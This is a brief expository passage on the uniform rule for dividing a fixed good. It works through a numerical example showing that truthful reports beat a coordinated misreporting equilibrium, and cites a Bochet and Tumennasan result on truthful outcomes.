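
It is more useful when ties are possible but limited, as when people divide a fixed amount of a good and have single-peaked preferences over their shares. The *uniform rule* gives each agent her preferred amount, subject to a common upper limit if total demand exceeds the supply and a common lower limit if it falls short. Suppose there are 6 units, and agents 1, 2 and 3 want 1, 2 and 4 units. Honest reports give them 1, 2 and 3. If all three claim to want 2, each gets 2 and nobody can change this alone. But if agents 1 and 3 both report truthfully, they get 1 and 3, and both are better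 off.

In this problem, unlike in the housing market, no third party benefits from the lies. Bochet and Tumennasan prove that under the uniform rule and a large class of similar rules, the truthful outcome is at least as good for everyone as any bad equilibrium, and better for at least one person.
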